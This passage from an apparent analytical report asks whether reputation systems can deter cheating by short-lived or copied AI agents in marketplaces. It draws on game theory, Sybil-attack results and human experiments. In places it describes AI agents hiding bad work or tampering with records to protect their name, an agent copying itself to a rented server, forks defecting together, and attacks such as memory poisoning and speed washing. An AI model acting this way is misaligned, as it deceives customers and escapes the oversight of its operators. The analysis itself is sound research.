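An entry fee for each new name serves the same purpose as dues, and it lets players trust newcomers from the start. If the organiser shares the fees among the existing players, no money is wasted. But players who stay only briefly won't get their money back, and others may stay on just to collect a share of the fees. An operator who opens a seller account for one task would pay the full fee and recover almost nothing.

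The organiser can remove the incentive to stay on by keeping the fees or giving them to charity, but this may put honest people off joining. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with players who stay for ten rounds on average and differ in wealth, so that the same sum of money matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. A rich player gains 1 by cheating and then has a 90% chance of having to pay the fee again, so the fee must be worth at least 1.11 to that player to deter cheating. The same fee is worth 111 to a poor player, who can expect to earn only 10 from the whole game and so won't join. If the fee were low enough for the poor to afford, the rich could cheat whenever they liked.

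A bond costs an honest player less than a fee, because the organiser returns the money unless the player misbehaves. But someone has to judge whether the player misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick mention this only in a footnote, and note that fees have the advantage of not needing a judge.

They prefer a different remedy, which they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for a given "arena", such as an auction site or a group of related forums. People can still use ordinary throwaway names, but other players defect against anyone who does. Choosing the identifier therefore commits a player to not coming back under another name, and players cooperate except when they make mistakes. The identifier is free, so both rich and poor people can join.

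The intermediary can certify a new name without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope and carbon paper. You write your new name on a sheet, seal it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and sign your real name on the outside. The intermediary checks that you haven't applied before and signs the envelope too. Its signature passes through the carbon paper onto the sheet inside, which you can then show to other players. Real systems can do this with a cryptographic method called a blind signature.

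The scheme has weak points. Everyone must start with a verified real identity, and a determined cheater could borrow other people's. The intermediary might also guess who is who by watching when new names appear, unless people wait a while before using them. Somebody also has to decide how wide an arena should be. In a wider arena, a bad record affects its owner in more places, but the arena also connects activities that people may have good reasons to keep apart. For AI agents, the organiser must also decide who counts as one person, since software is easy to copy. If the intermediary issues names to operators, an operator gets no extra names by copying its agent.

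### How much tracing is enough

Between the extremes of fixed names and free names, a marketplace can sometimes connect a new account to an old one, for example because both pay out to the same bank account. Let linkage, λ, be the chance that misconduct is traced to the agent's next identity. The grim-trigger condition from the previous section extends easily to this case, though the extension is this report's own illustration and does not come from the papers discussed here.

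An agent that cheats gains T − R in the current round. With probability λ, others recognise it under its next name and defect against it from then on, which costs it R − P in every later round. With probability 1 − λ it carries on with a clean name as if nothing had happened. With a continuation probability of δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). So cooperation requires

λ · δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

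This is the ordinary grim-trigger condition when λ is 1. If λ is 0, the left side is 0 and cheating always yields more than cooperating. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, R − P and T − R are both 2, and the condition simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

| Continuation probability δ | Expected later rounds | Smallest λ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1/3 |
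| 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1/99 |

A marketplace that catches one returning cheater in nine can therefore deter a seller who expects nine more orders. A seller who expects only one more order is deterred only if it is certain to be caught. Below δ = 0.5, no amount of tracing is enough, which includes a known last order, where δ is 0.

Here, δ belongs to whoever decides whether to cheat. Tracing accounts to operators can therefore work very well even when agents are short-lived, if the operator makes that decision, but not if the instance makes it and cares only about its own task.

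The condition assumes that newcomers are treated the same as everyone else. If they are treated worse, a cheater that escapes tracing still loses something by starting again. Suppose starting again costs D in dues or fees. With δ at 0.9 and no tracing, cooperation needs 0.9 × D to be at least 2, so D must be at least about 2.2, which is less than the value of one round of mutual cooperation. Dues and tracing can therefore replace each other to some extent, but honest newcomers have to pay dues too, whereas accurate tracing affects only cheaters. The formula leaves out the harm done when tracing blames the wrong account.

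### Many names at once

A cheater can also run several names at once, present them as independent parties, and have them recommend each other. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network can tell that two others are separate machines when it knows them only through their messages. If no trusted body vouches for them, the only direct test is to set a task that one machine couldn't manage alone, such as solving a separate puzzle for each identity within a time limit.

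Douceur proved four simple results about such tests:

- A machine with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten machines.
- If the tests take place at different times, one machine can pass as any number, because it reuses the same resources for each test.
- If members accept anyone whom a certain number of existing identities vouch for, attackers who control that many identities can admit as many fakes as they like.
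- If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest machine can get different fakes accepted by different groups, and those groups will then vouch for all of them.

Without an authority, a network can rule out fakes only if all members have nearly the same resources, everyone tests everyone at the same moment, and the number of members who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of bad members in the system. Douceur considered these conditions impractical on a large scale. They are no easier to meet among AI operators, whose resources range from a laptop to a data centre.

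The second result also covers whitewashing, since opening one account after another is a slower way of presenting many identities. A marketplace that needs irreplaceable names therefore needs something like Friedman and Resnick's intermediary. But Douceur defines authorities broadly enough to include the body that allocates internet addresses or a company that builds cryptographic keys into hardware. The theorem also addresses whether fakes are possible, while a market may only need them to be unprofitable.

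Another approach is to let the fakes in and calculate reputations so that they don't help. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied functions that score each member of a network based on who trusts whom. Such a function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on members' names. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, is symmetric. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function can stop a member from using fakes to catch up with someone who ranked higher. According to lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, this is true even if the member can add only one fake.

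Suppose a seller who can create unlimited fake accounts wants to match a better-rated rival. The seller can build a fake copy of the entire network, with a fake customer for every real one and a fake twin of the rival, all linked in the same way as the originals. A scoring function that uses only the pattern of links must give the twin the same score as the rival.

The theorem doesn't apply to functions that treat some members differently, such as those that measure trust from the point of view of the person asking. One method, called maximum flow, treats trust like water in pipes and measures how much could flow from a particular buyer to a seller through the chain of past dealings between them. Fake members can pass any amount of trust among themselves, but they can't get more from the buyer than the buyer's own links carry. *Anduin* (2026) applies this method to marketplaces for AI agents.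 A stranger's score can't exceed the amount the buyer has paid to sellers it already knows, and an attacker can't raise that limit.

This protection makes the scores less useful. When several sellers reach the ceiling, the score can't rank them. A buyer who has never bought anything has a ceiling of zero and learns nothing from the scores. Most customers who need a single contract translated are in this position, and they have the most use for other buyers' opinions.

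Researchers also disagree about how much the method protects. Loiseau lists maximum flow as safe against fakes that try to raise a score but not against fakes that try to improve a ranking, and lists a related method, PathRank, as safe against both. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that maximum flow is safe in both respects, but that Cheng and Friedman's definitions of safety are too weak because they look at the best score that any one fake can reach. An operator with a thousand fakes could do very well by getting a little business through each, even if none of them outranked anybody. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total gain from all the fakes with the operator's honest work. Maximum flow fails by that measure, because the total gain can grow without limit while the work stays the same.

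Some defences look for the boundary between real and fake accounts instead. They assume real accounts are well connected to each other and have few links to the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), which reviews these methods, notes that attacks at the edges of a network can defeat them.

### A good name is also worth cashing in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every round is worth the same to a veteran. Real sellers with good records get more and larger orders, so they have more to lose by cheating but also more to gain from it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a model to find out which effect is stronger. It is intended for AI agents that trade through public blockchain registries, where anyone can open a new identity.

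Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. The reputation level F is its average score, and the maturity M measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the simulations, v = √(F × M). An agent with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.9 gets 90% of the maximum volume, while one with the same score and a maturity of 0.1 gets 30%.

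In each period the agent either works honestly or takes the money. Honest work earns a fee f on the volume, minus the cost of whatever quality the agent provides. Cheating earns a larger share θ of the volume, minus a fixed cost κᴿ of getting back into business. The market may also require a stake, a deposit equal to a share κˢ of the volume, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. An honest agent gets the stake back but pays a holding cost a per period on each unit of it, because it can't use the money for anything else. With a linear holding cost, the payoffs in one period are:

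- honest work: f·v − a·κˢ·v − the cost of quality
- cheating: (θ − κˢ)·v − κᴿ

In the baseline, the fee is 6% of the volume, a cheat can take 70%, and re-entry costs 0.05 on a scale where the maximum volume is 1. The paper assumes these values rather than estimating them from market data.

If an agent cheats and keeps its name, its score moves part of the way towards the bad review and its maturity doesn't change. For example, if each period's feedback counts for a tenth of the score, an agent with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.81 and keeps most of its customers. If the agent takes a new name instead, F and M both fall to 0.01, and it restarts with 1% of the maximum volume.

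Gatta and colleagues conclude that forcing a cheating agent to change its name deters cheating better than letting it keep the old one. They prove this for the case where a given reputation is worth the same under both rules, and their simulations generally support it. Friedman and Resnick treat a change of name as the cheater's escape because, in their model, everyone shuns a name that has broken the rules, so its holder is glad to drop it. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an offence does little damage to the name's average rating, so the old name stays valuable. A new name is a harsh punishment only because customers hardly trust newcomers, so the model already has a form of dues built in. A market where new accounts quickly won large orders would lose most of this deterrent.

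The simplest comparison ignores the future altogether. Leaving out the cost of quality, cheating pays better than honest work in the current period, at least for an agent with the maximum volume, whenever the stake is below

[θ − f − κᴿ / v(1, 1)] / (1 − a).

If the holding cost a is 3%, the baseline gives (0.70 − 0.06 − 0.05) / 0.97, or about 0.61. An agent that handles $1,000 of business at a time would have to deposit about $610.

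Most agents have some future to protect, so this threshold usually overstates the stake they need. To account for the future, Gatta and colleagues give the agent a discount factor β, which works like δ, and compare the total value of staying honest with that of cheating and starting again. They derive exact formulas for the limiting case in which reputations change extremely slowly. In that case, an agent that starts again stays at 1% of the maximum volume permanently, which is close to the harshest punishment possible in this model.

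With β at 0.9 and the baseline numbers, the formulas give these lifetime values:

| Volume entrusted | Honest, no stake | Cheats once, no stake | Honest, 8% stake | Cheats once, 8% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.259 | 0.234 |
| 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.403 | 0.389 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.576 | 0.575 |

Without a stake, an agent with less than about 45% of the maximum volume stays honest and one with more cheats, so the agents with the best reputations are the ones that cheat. A stake of about 8% is just enough to stop all of them, compared with 61% for an agent that ignores the future. The stake can be this small because reputation already provides most of the deterrent.

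An agent on its last order has no future business to lose and no re-entry cost to pay, so its required stake rises to (0.70 − 0.06) / 0.97, or about 66% of the volume. That is roughly eight times what was enough when it expected to stay in business. Stakes set for sellers that expect to stay for years will not deter one that is about to leave.

Without a stake, the effect of a better reputation on the temptation to cheat depends on how θ, the share of volume the agent can take once, compares with f/(1 − β), the fees it would earn on the same volume for as long as it stays in business. In the baseline, θ is 70%, which equals the fees from about twelve periods. If an agent expects fewer periods than that, cheating becomes more tempting as its reputation grows, because the amount it could steal rises faster than the value of its future fees; if it expects more, cheating becomes less tempting.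 If β is 0.95, or twenty periods on average, the formulas give no volume at which cheating pays.

So a good rating can be reassuring if the seller will be around for years but a warning if it won't, and buyers can't tell which from the rating alone.

Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically to see how far these results extend, using up to 300 values each of F, M and quality. When each period changes the reputation by a thousandth, the numerical boundary between honest and cheating agents almost coincides with the formula. As the rate rises towards a fifth, the boundary moves away from the formula, and more reputation can raise the temptation to cheat in some positions and lower it in others. Larger stakes and more patient agents generally shrink the range of reputations at which cheating pays.

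The model assumes that feedback always reflects the true quality, nobody fakes reviews, and an agent that cheats always loses its stake. Cheating would be easier without these assumptions. The last one requires somebody to establish that the agent cheated, and Friedman and Resnick hoped to do without such an authority.

### What stakes cost honest agents

A cheat loses its stake once, while an honest agent pays to hold its stake in every period. With a holding cost of 3% per period, a stake of 61% of volume costs an honest agent 1.8% of its volume each period, or about 30% of its fee income. A stake of 8% costs it 4% of its fee income.

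If holding the stake is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. This happens when the holding cost a is greater than 1 − β, because an honest agent then pays more over its lifetime to hold each unit of stake than a cheat would lose by forfeiting it. For example, with β at 0.95 and a holding cost of 7.5%, each $1 of stake costs the honest agent $1.50 in total. Gatta and colleagues prove that in the slow-changing case, as long as the holding cost stays below the fee, this reduces the advantage of honesty but never leads an honest agent to cheat. They have not analysed stakes so large that holding them uses up the whole fee, but suspect that these could be self-defeating.

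The market can make stakes less expensive by paying interest on them, or by accepting assets that the agent has little other use for. Gatta and colleagues recommend setting the stake no higher than needed to prevent cheating, partly because a larger stake can lower quality. They find that agents that never cheat put in the same effort or less when the stake is larger. An agent works to improve its score and attract more business, and that business is worth less if each order requires a costly deposit. Effort also tends to fall as the score rises, since there is less left to gain, and to increase with maturity, since a well-supported score brings in more work.

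In the model, "cheating" means taking the customer's money and disappearing. If the translation agent delivers the contract but skips the line-by-line check, it still counts as an honest agent that has chosen low quality. It keeps its stake, and a larger stake could make it more likely to skip the check.

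## Models and arguments: whether a short-lived or copied agent has a reputation to lose

A firm often keeps its reputation longer than it keeps any of its workers. Long before AI agents did paid work, economists therefore asked why someone about to leave would protect a name that will soon belong to someone else. Most of the possible reasons they found require the person to stay for a while or to get paid on leaving, and an AI instance that runs for one order does neither.

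### Members who leave at different times

Crémer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that an organisation with no end date can get more cooperation from members with finite careers than would be expected in a one-off game, because members come and go at different times and the group never reaches a last round. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, describes the mechanism as a threat by future generations to punish the current one if it behaves badly.

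Suppose a team has ten members, each of whom stays for ten months, with one leaving and one joining each month. Making an effort takes 3 from a member's own payoff and adds 1 to the payoff of each of the ten, including that member. The member loses 2 overall, so nobody would make the effort if the team worked together for only one month. But suppose members are expected to work for nine months and may stop in their tenth, and that everyone stops working for good if anyone stops early. A member who stops in month nine gains 2 that month but loses the 9 that the others' effort would have brought them in month ten, so they keep working, as do members with more months left.

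In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle describe a "seniority equilibrium" in which members contribute until a set age and shirk from then on. This fits Crémer's finding that an organisation may do best by giving the youngest workers the most arduous tasks, since they have the most to lose.

The member in month ten still has no reason to work, and the arrangement only keeps the lapse short and predictable. A pool of agents that each ran for months could use a rule like this, but a series of instances that each exist for one order could not, because every instance would always be in the same position as the member in month ten.

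Even among people, overlap between old and new members may raise cooperation only slightly. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-person groups that replaced one member at a time to groups that replaced both at once, and found at best weak evidence that overlap helps. New members responded to the group's history, but not enough to raise cooperation much.

*Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004) studies organization members who resemble AI instances more closely. Each one replaces a predecessor with the same preferences and knows the past only from what that predecessor chooses to say. An instance that starts by reading its predecessor's notes is in much the same position. If the predecessor cheated a customer, it could write that the customer was at fault, and its successor couldn't check unless the operator kept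 separate logs.

### Names that someone can sell

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, gave departing owners a more direct reason to behave well. Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective* that the firm in Kreps's theory is an intangible name under which a series of short-lived employers make decisions, and each has a stake in keeping the name good. A set of course notes, *Kreps (1990)* (2010), describes that stake as the name's resale value. A seller buys the name and can resell it at the same price after one period, but it is worthless if the seller has abused it.

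With the payoffs used so far, a seller with a trusted name earns 3 by serving the customer properly and 5 by cheating. If the name cost p, an honest seller recovers p by reselling it and ends up with 3, while a cheat loses p and ends up with 5 − p. So an honest seller earns at least as much as a cheat if p is at least 2, even though each seller works for only one period.

Kreps's theory allows people to be short-lived but needs the name to last, because the name's price depends on the next seller being willing to pay it. If everyone expects the name to be worthless tomorrow, nobody will pay for it today. If everyone knows the date on which the name will disappear, its last owner can't resell it and will cheat. Customers will see this coming, so nobody will want to be the last owner. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier owner, so the name has no value from the start.

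In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Tadelis made the value of names less fragile by assuming that customers can't see when a name changes hands. Whoever buys a good name can then charge more than an unknown seller, at least until their own work exposes them, and people keep trading names even over a finite horizon. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis found that this trade makes incentives "ageless". Owners close to retirement have as much reason to work hard as young ones, because they want to sell the name.

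But the same secrecy makes the name less informative. Tadelis found no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names, so customers can't rely on a name to tell able owners from less able ones. If changes of ownership become public, the market for names can collapse, which would remove the incentive it gave retiring owners.

In *Norms and the theory of the firm*, Hart asks why a company's reputation for fair dealing doesn't leave with its chief executive. He considers Tadelis's answer a useful start, but doubts that a firm's reputation matters only when many customers can't see a change of ownership. In *Something to Prove*, Bar-Isaac (2004) argues that a senior with an established record can't credibly promise to work hard when working alone, but will work to maintain the firm's reputation if junior colleagues may buy them out.

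Hart's doubt seems fair for a firm with well-known managers. It applies less to an online seller account, where customers usually don't know who or what is behind the name. If the operator of our translation agent is leaving the trade and can sell the account, the operator has a reason to want tonight's last contract checked. The instance that checks it gets none of the money from the sale, so a market for names can lengthen the operator's horizon without changing the instance's.

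### Names that many members share

Tirole studies reputations that belong to a whole group, such as a country's officials or a car maker's workforce. Outsiders see an individual's record imperfectly, so they also judge the individual by the group. If outsiders couldn't see individual conduct at all and the group couldn't punish its members, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation.

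A member of a group can have something to lose in two ways. Trading partners may find out about past cheating and refuse the person good work, which Tirole calls direct exclusion. Car buyers can't do this because they don't know who built their car, but the firm can fire workers it catches doing bad work, which he calls delegated exclusion. The threat of being fired deters shirking only if the job is worth keeping. A firm with a poor reputation charges less, so it has less to share with its workers. They then don't much mind being fired, and the firm's quality stays poor.

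Tirole also shows how one bad episode can ruin a group's reputation permanently. His model has agents who are always honest, agents who always cheat, and opportunists, who do whatever pays. Suppose 20% of agents are always honest, 10% always cheat and 70% are opportunists. New agents replace a tenth of the population each period, and a partner discovers past cheating half the time. Partners offer the better work only to someone at least 80% likely to be honest.

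In normal times, opportunists don't cheat, and an agent with no known offence is about 94% likely to be honest. Then, for one period, cheating becomes so profitable that every opportunist cheats. In Tirole's model, they keep cheating afterwards because their records are already stained. In the next period, an agent with no known offence is only about 42% likely to be honest, even if no new opportunist cheats. The figure would take eleven periods to climb back above 80%.

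New opportunists won't wait that long. If the better work is worth an extra 10 per period and cheating is worth 4, staying honest pays in normal times but not after ten periods of undeserved suspicion. So newcomers cheat too, the next newcomers face the same suspicion, and trust never returns. A crackdown lasting one period doesn't help. (The numbers are only illustrative, but they satisfy Tirole's conditions.)

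AI agents may share a reputation because many instances work under one seller account or because customers judge an agent by the model it runs on. If many agents built on one model cheat, buyers could become suspicious of all agents built on it, and careful operators would then gain little from being careful. Tirole's result requires that partners don't know how long an agent has been around, so a marketplace could partly protect newcomers by showing when each account opened.

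Delegated exclusion works differently for copies. A firm that fires a bad worker can expect a better replacement because it hires from a mixed population, but an operator who replaces a bad instance with another from the same model and instructions gets the same agent back. To get a better one, the operator has to change the model or the instructions, which improves later work but gave the original instance no reason to behave well.

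### An instance that cares about its successors

None of these models gives an instance that handles only one order a reason of its own to behave well, but it could have one if it cared what happened to later instances that use the same name. As its own illustration, this report extends the grim-trigger condition to that case.

Suppose each instance fills one order and stops, and after each order the name carries on with probability δ. The instance gives weight w to the payoffs of later holders of the name. If w is 0, they don't matter to it, and if w is 1, they matter as much as its own. Misconduct is traced to the next identity with probability λ, as before. Cheating gains the instance T − R, and costs its successors R − P on every later order if buyers make the connection. So the instance cooperates if

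λ · w · δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this becomes λ · w ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

| Chance that the name gets another order (δ) | Smallest w if tracing is certain | Smallest w if tracing works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none is enough |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Here δ describes the name, not the instance. An instance that knows it is on its last order can still have a reason to check the translation, provided the name has a future and the instance cares slightly about that future. If the name is expected to receive a hundred more orders, a weight w of about one hundredth is enough. If w is 0, the name's future gives the instance no reason to check, however long that future is.

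The formula assumes that later instances will use the good reputation honestly. If tonight's instance expects tomorrow's to cheat on its first order, it has less to protect, and buyers who expect the same will not trust either instance.

### Forks that cheat together

Copying changes the other side of the comparison. Suppose the agent forks into n copies that share a seller name and take an order each, and all of them cheat before the first bad review appears. Together they gain n(T − R). If the name could expect only one order at a time in future, what they lose is no larger than before, so cooperation requires

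λ · w · δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ n(T − R).

At δ = 0.9, with certain tracing and full concern for successors, the left side is 18 and the right side is 2n, so cheating is profitable when n exceeds 9. If λ · w is one half, cheating is profitable with five or more copies.

Some AI agents are not hard to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay about agents that spread by copying themselves, looks at OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB. In the essay's example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it rents a server, uploads the files and starts a second instance with the same personality and apparent goals.

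The fork is dangerous because orders increase suddenly before anyone has reviewed the work. If the seller could keep ten copies busy every day from now on, a ruined name would also cost ten times as much, and n would drop out of the formula. A marketplace could also limit the damage by capping the number of unreviewed orders an account may open, which caps n regardless of how many copies there are.

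The formula treats the copies as making one decision together. That is reasonable if the operator decides for all of them, or if copies with the same model and instructions tend to respond alike to the same situation. But each copy might instead decide alone, counting its own payoff and the future of the name but not the other copies' gains. With w at 1, a copy that expects the rest to be honest compares a gain of 2 with a loss of 18 and stays honest. If it expects even one of them to cheat and the offence to be traced, it expects that the name will be lost anyway, so it might as well cheat too.

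Shared goals can therefore discourage or encourage defection. An instance that shares its successors' goals has more reason to protect the reputation they will inherit. If it also values the gains of copies running at the same time, it has more reason to join them in defecting, which damages that reputation.

### What determines w, and what the evidence shows

If the principal sets the policy and the instance follows it, w doesn't matter. If the instance has some discretion, the operator can try to raise w through instructions, for example by telling the agent that its job is to keep the shop in business. A developer could try to do the same through training, or could train the agent to do careful work for its own sake, which removes the temptation even if the agent doesn't care about its successors.

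Copies of a model don't automatically care about each other. If the goal is "keep this shop profitable", every copy has the same aim, so w is close to 1. If the goal is "finish my task as cheaply as possible", every copy has the same instruction, but "my task" refers to a different order for each, so w can be 0.

There is little evidence about w in actual models, but a study by Douglas and colleagues bears on whether instructions can change it. According to Hu and colleagues, the study varied whether a model took itself to be a single instance, the weights, a persona, or a whole system with its tools and memory. This changed the model's behaviour as much as changing its goals did. The models' descriptions of themselves also shifted with what the interviewer expected. An operator might therefore get different work on the last order by telling the agent "you are this shop's translator" instead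 of "you are this session". Hu and colleagues report no test of that. Researchers could test it easily by giving a model a final order, varying whether another instance will inherit the seller name, and counting how often the model skips the check.

A high w also has a drawback, because an instance that cares about the name's future can protect it either by doing good work or by hiding bad work. Anthropic lists protecting another model as an example in its discussion of agents that pursue their own motives against a user's instructions. Raising w makes agents more careful only if they can't easily tamper with the record.

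### The case that reputation cannot work for these agents

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents because it depends on eight conditions that human bodies more or less guarantee and software does not.

| Condition | What reputation requires | Why Hu and colleagues think agents fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings describe whoever acts next | Operators can replace any part behind the name |
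| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Behaviour drifts, and a new prompt can change it |
| Iteration | The same party comes back | A different configuration may come back instead |
| Memory | The agent and the community both remember | Operators can erase the agent's memory, and attackers can add to it |
| Observability | Others see what happened, or hear of it reliably | An agent may behave well only when watched |
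| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad name hurts its holder | Experience doesn't change the weights |
| Costly identity | A fresh start is expensive | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Each agent works within its own context |

They trace these failures to four features of agents: they are assembled from replaceable parts, their personas are easy to switch, their memory is separate from the model, and anyone with the files can copy them. They cite findings that assigning a persona can make a model's output up to six times as toxic, and that one attack planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success.

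They argue that four consequences follow. First, buyers can't identify the agent, because a registered name or wallet identifies the container, not what is inside it. Second, buyers can't predict the agent's behaviour from its record. Third, the rating then loses its credibility and becomes a tool for fraud. In what the paper calls speed washing, an agent completes many small jobs at machine speed, builds a good record within hours, and exploits it in one large deal. Fourth, punishment doesn't reform the agent. If an operator writes into the context that the agent has been to jail for misconduct, the agent may express remorse, but the lesson disappears when the context resets.

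The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have not settled whether to hold the personality state responsible, treat it as a symptom, or hold the one body responsible for everything. Hu and colleagues think AI agents are an even harder case because they don't share a body.

The paper answers several objections. Corporations have reputations without bodies, but a corporation has shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. Better training may make a persona more stable, but the operator can still swap or copy the agent's parts. Continual learning could give agents a lasting memory of punishment, but it would also keep changing how they behave.

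Hu and colleagues argue that holding the operator accountable will gradually stop working. Most of today's services have an operator who can bear the consequences. As agents delegate to other agents, the person nominally in charge may take the blame for things they neither understood nor controlled. In the last stage nobody is in charge, as when an owner abandons an agent that keeps running, or an agent pays for its own computing. Hu and colleagues expect the market to move towards these later stages.

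### How far the argument goes

Much of Hu and colleagues' list corresponds to terms in the successor condition. Persistent and costly identity affect λ, iteration affects δ, and sensitivity to sanctions affects w. None of these has to be perfect for the condition to hold. At δ = 0.9, it holds if a marketplace traces a third of offences and the instance gives its successors a third of the weight it gives itself. Hu and colleagues show convincingly that λ and w may be low, but they would have to show that the product is nearly zero to conclude that reputation can't work. It clearly isn't nearly zero for an identifiable operator who chooses the agent's policy.

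They also overstate the impossibility results. They describe dues for newcomers as destroying the market, but in Friedman and Resnick's model with ten-round stays, dues reduce the average payoff by about 5%. They say that no reputation function can resist fake identities, whereas Cheng and Friedman proved this only for symmetric functions. They concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but count this as economic regulation, not reputation.

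The argument seems weakest to me on sensitivity to sanctions. Hu and colleagues describe this sensitivity largely in terms of pain, and cite brain studies of social exclusion. But a sanction can change conduct without hurting the instance, as when a bad review leads the operator to fix the prompt or the developer to retrain the model. Hu and colleagues reply that retraining is a technical process and not moral growth. That is true, but a buyer who needs an accurate contract doesn't need the translator to have grown morally.

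Buyers can also reduce badly rated sellers' share of trade by avoiding them, even if none of those sellers improves. Hu and colleagues themselves cite an evolutionary condition for cooperation, which requires that the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn less become rarer even if no agent learns from punishment or minds it.

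Deterrence also doesn't require an agent to remember being punished. Hu and colleagues say that frozen weights rule out the lasting expectations on which deterrence depends. But the agent needs the expectation only while it decides whether to check the translation, and training or an instruction read at the start of every session can supply it. The agent also needs some reason to care. Whether it has one is a question about w, and frozen weights don't settle it.

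Their point about prediction is harder to answer, and it also affects deterrence. Buyers have a reason to punish a bad record only if it helps them predict the next job. A human translator who skimped last week can't credibly say it was somebody else, but an operator can say it has since replaced the model, and this may be true. If buyers accept that explanation, the operator escapes punishment without changing its name, but if they never accept it, an operator that has fixed the problem gets no credit.

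Hu and colleagues treat a hidden change behind a name as a way of laundering reputation, but in Tadelis's models a hidden change of owner is what gives the departing owner a reason to work. Customers learn less from a name that may have changed hands, but they may get better service from an owner who is about to sell it. Whether the information lost outweighs the effort gained depends on how often names change hands and how much the new holders differ from the old.

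A record can also be useful when it deters nobody. If an operator keeps the same model, instructions and tools for a year, the ratings describe how that configuration behaves, and a buyer can use them even if w is 0 and the account is about to close. This fails if the agent behaves differently when it knows that no review can matter, because the record contains no orders completed under that condition. A model that does the same work whether or not anyone will review it would be more predictable on its last order than most people, who have their own interests.

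Agents with no owner are the most difficult case, but reputation may still constrain them. An agent that pays for its own computing has to keep finding customers, so a bad reputation could shut it down, whereas an operator might keep a badly rated agent running at a loss. The ownerless agent could still copy its 50 KB of files to another server and open a new account, so the threat from a bad reputation depends on how hard it is to establish a new identity.

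## Laboratory experiments with people

In theory, a payoff-maximising player cheats in a known last round. Economists have paid volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma to find out how many real people do so, and how far the cheating spreads into earlier rounds. In a typical experiment, each person plays a series of short games, with the same anonymous partner throughout a game and a new partner for the next. The experimenter can see how people behave near a known end, and how that behaviour changes after they have played several games.

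### Learning to cooperate, then to defect

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld played 25 games of ten rounds each. In every round, each student set a high or a low price. If both partners set a high price, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both set a low price, each earned 10. A student who undercut a partner earned 145, and the partner lost 50.

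The students first learned to cooperate, and only later to defect near the end of each game. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and both students defected in every round after the first defection. Selten and Stoecker tracked the round in which each student planned to defect first, counting "never" as round 11. The average fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, and reached 5.5 in one of the six groups. Three students never planned to defect, and wrote that they refused on principle.

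These averages rely partly on guesswork, because when the partner defected first, the experimenters had to infer the student's plan from written comments and stated expectations. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) add in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the students included in the average changed from game to game. But the same trend appeared in all six groups, so these problems probably don't explain all of it.

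Selten and Stoecker couldn't tell whether cooperation would eventually disappear. They suggested that students adjust their plans after each game. A student whose partner defected first tends to plan to defect a round earlier next time. A student who defected first may wonder whether waiting would have earned more, and plan to defect a round later. In calculations for a large population, the outcome could depend on tiny differences in these tendencies. In one example, nearly everyone ended up planning to defect in one of the last three rounds if students moved their plans earlier 26.4% of the time after a partner defected first, but in one of the first three rounds if they did so 26.5% of the time.

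Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, seemed to find the opposite trend, with players defecting later as they played more games. Fourteen people played 20 ten-round games, and the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. Cooperation in round one rose from 36% to 86%, while cooperation in round ten fell from 14% to zero.

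Andreoni and Miller compared these partners with a group of strangers, who played 200 single rounds and changed partners every round. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat. The chance of this was 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other. By the end of the experiment, all three groups with ten-round games cooperated more than 60% of the time in round one and less than 10% in round ten. The strangers cooperated less than 30% of the time in their last ten rounds.

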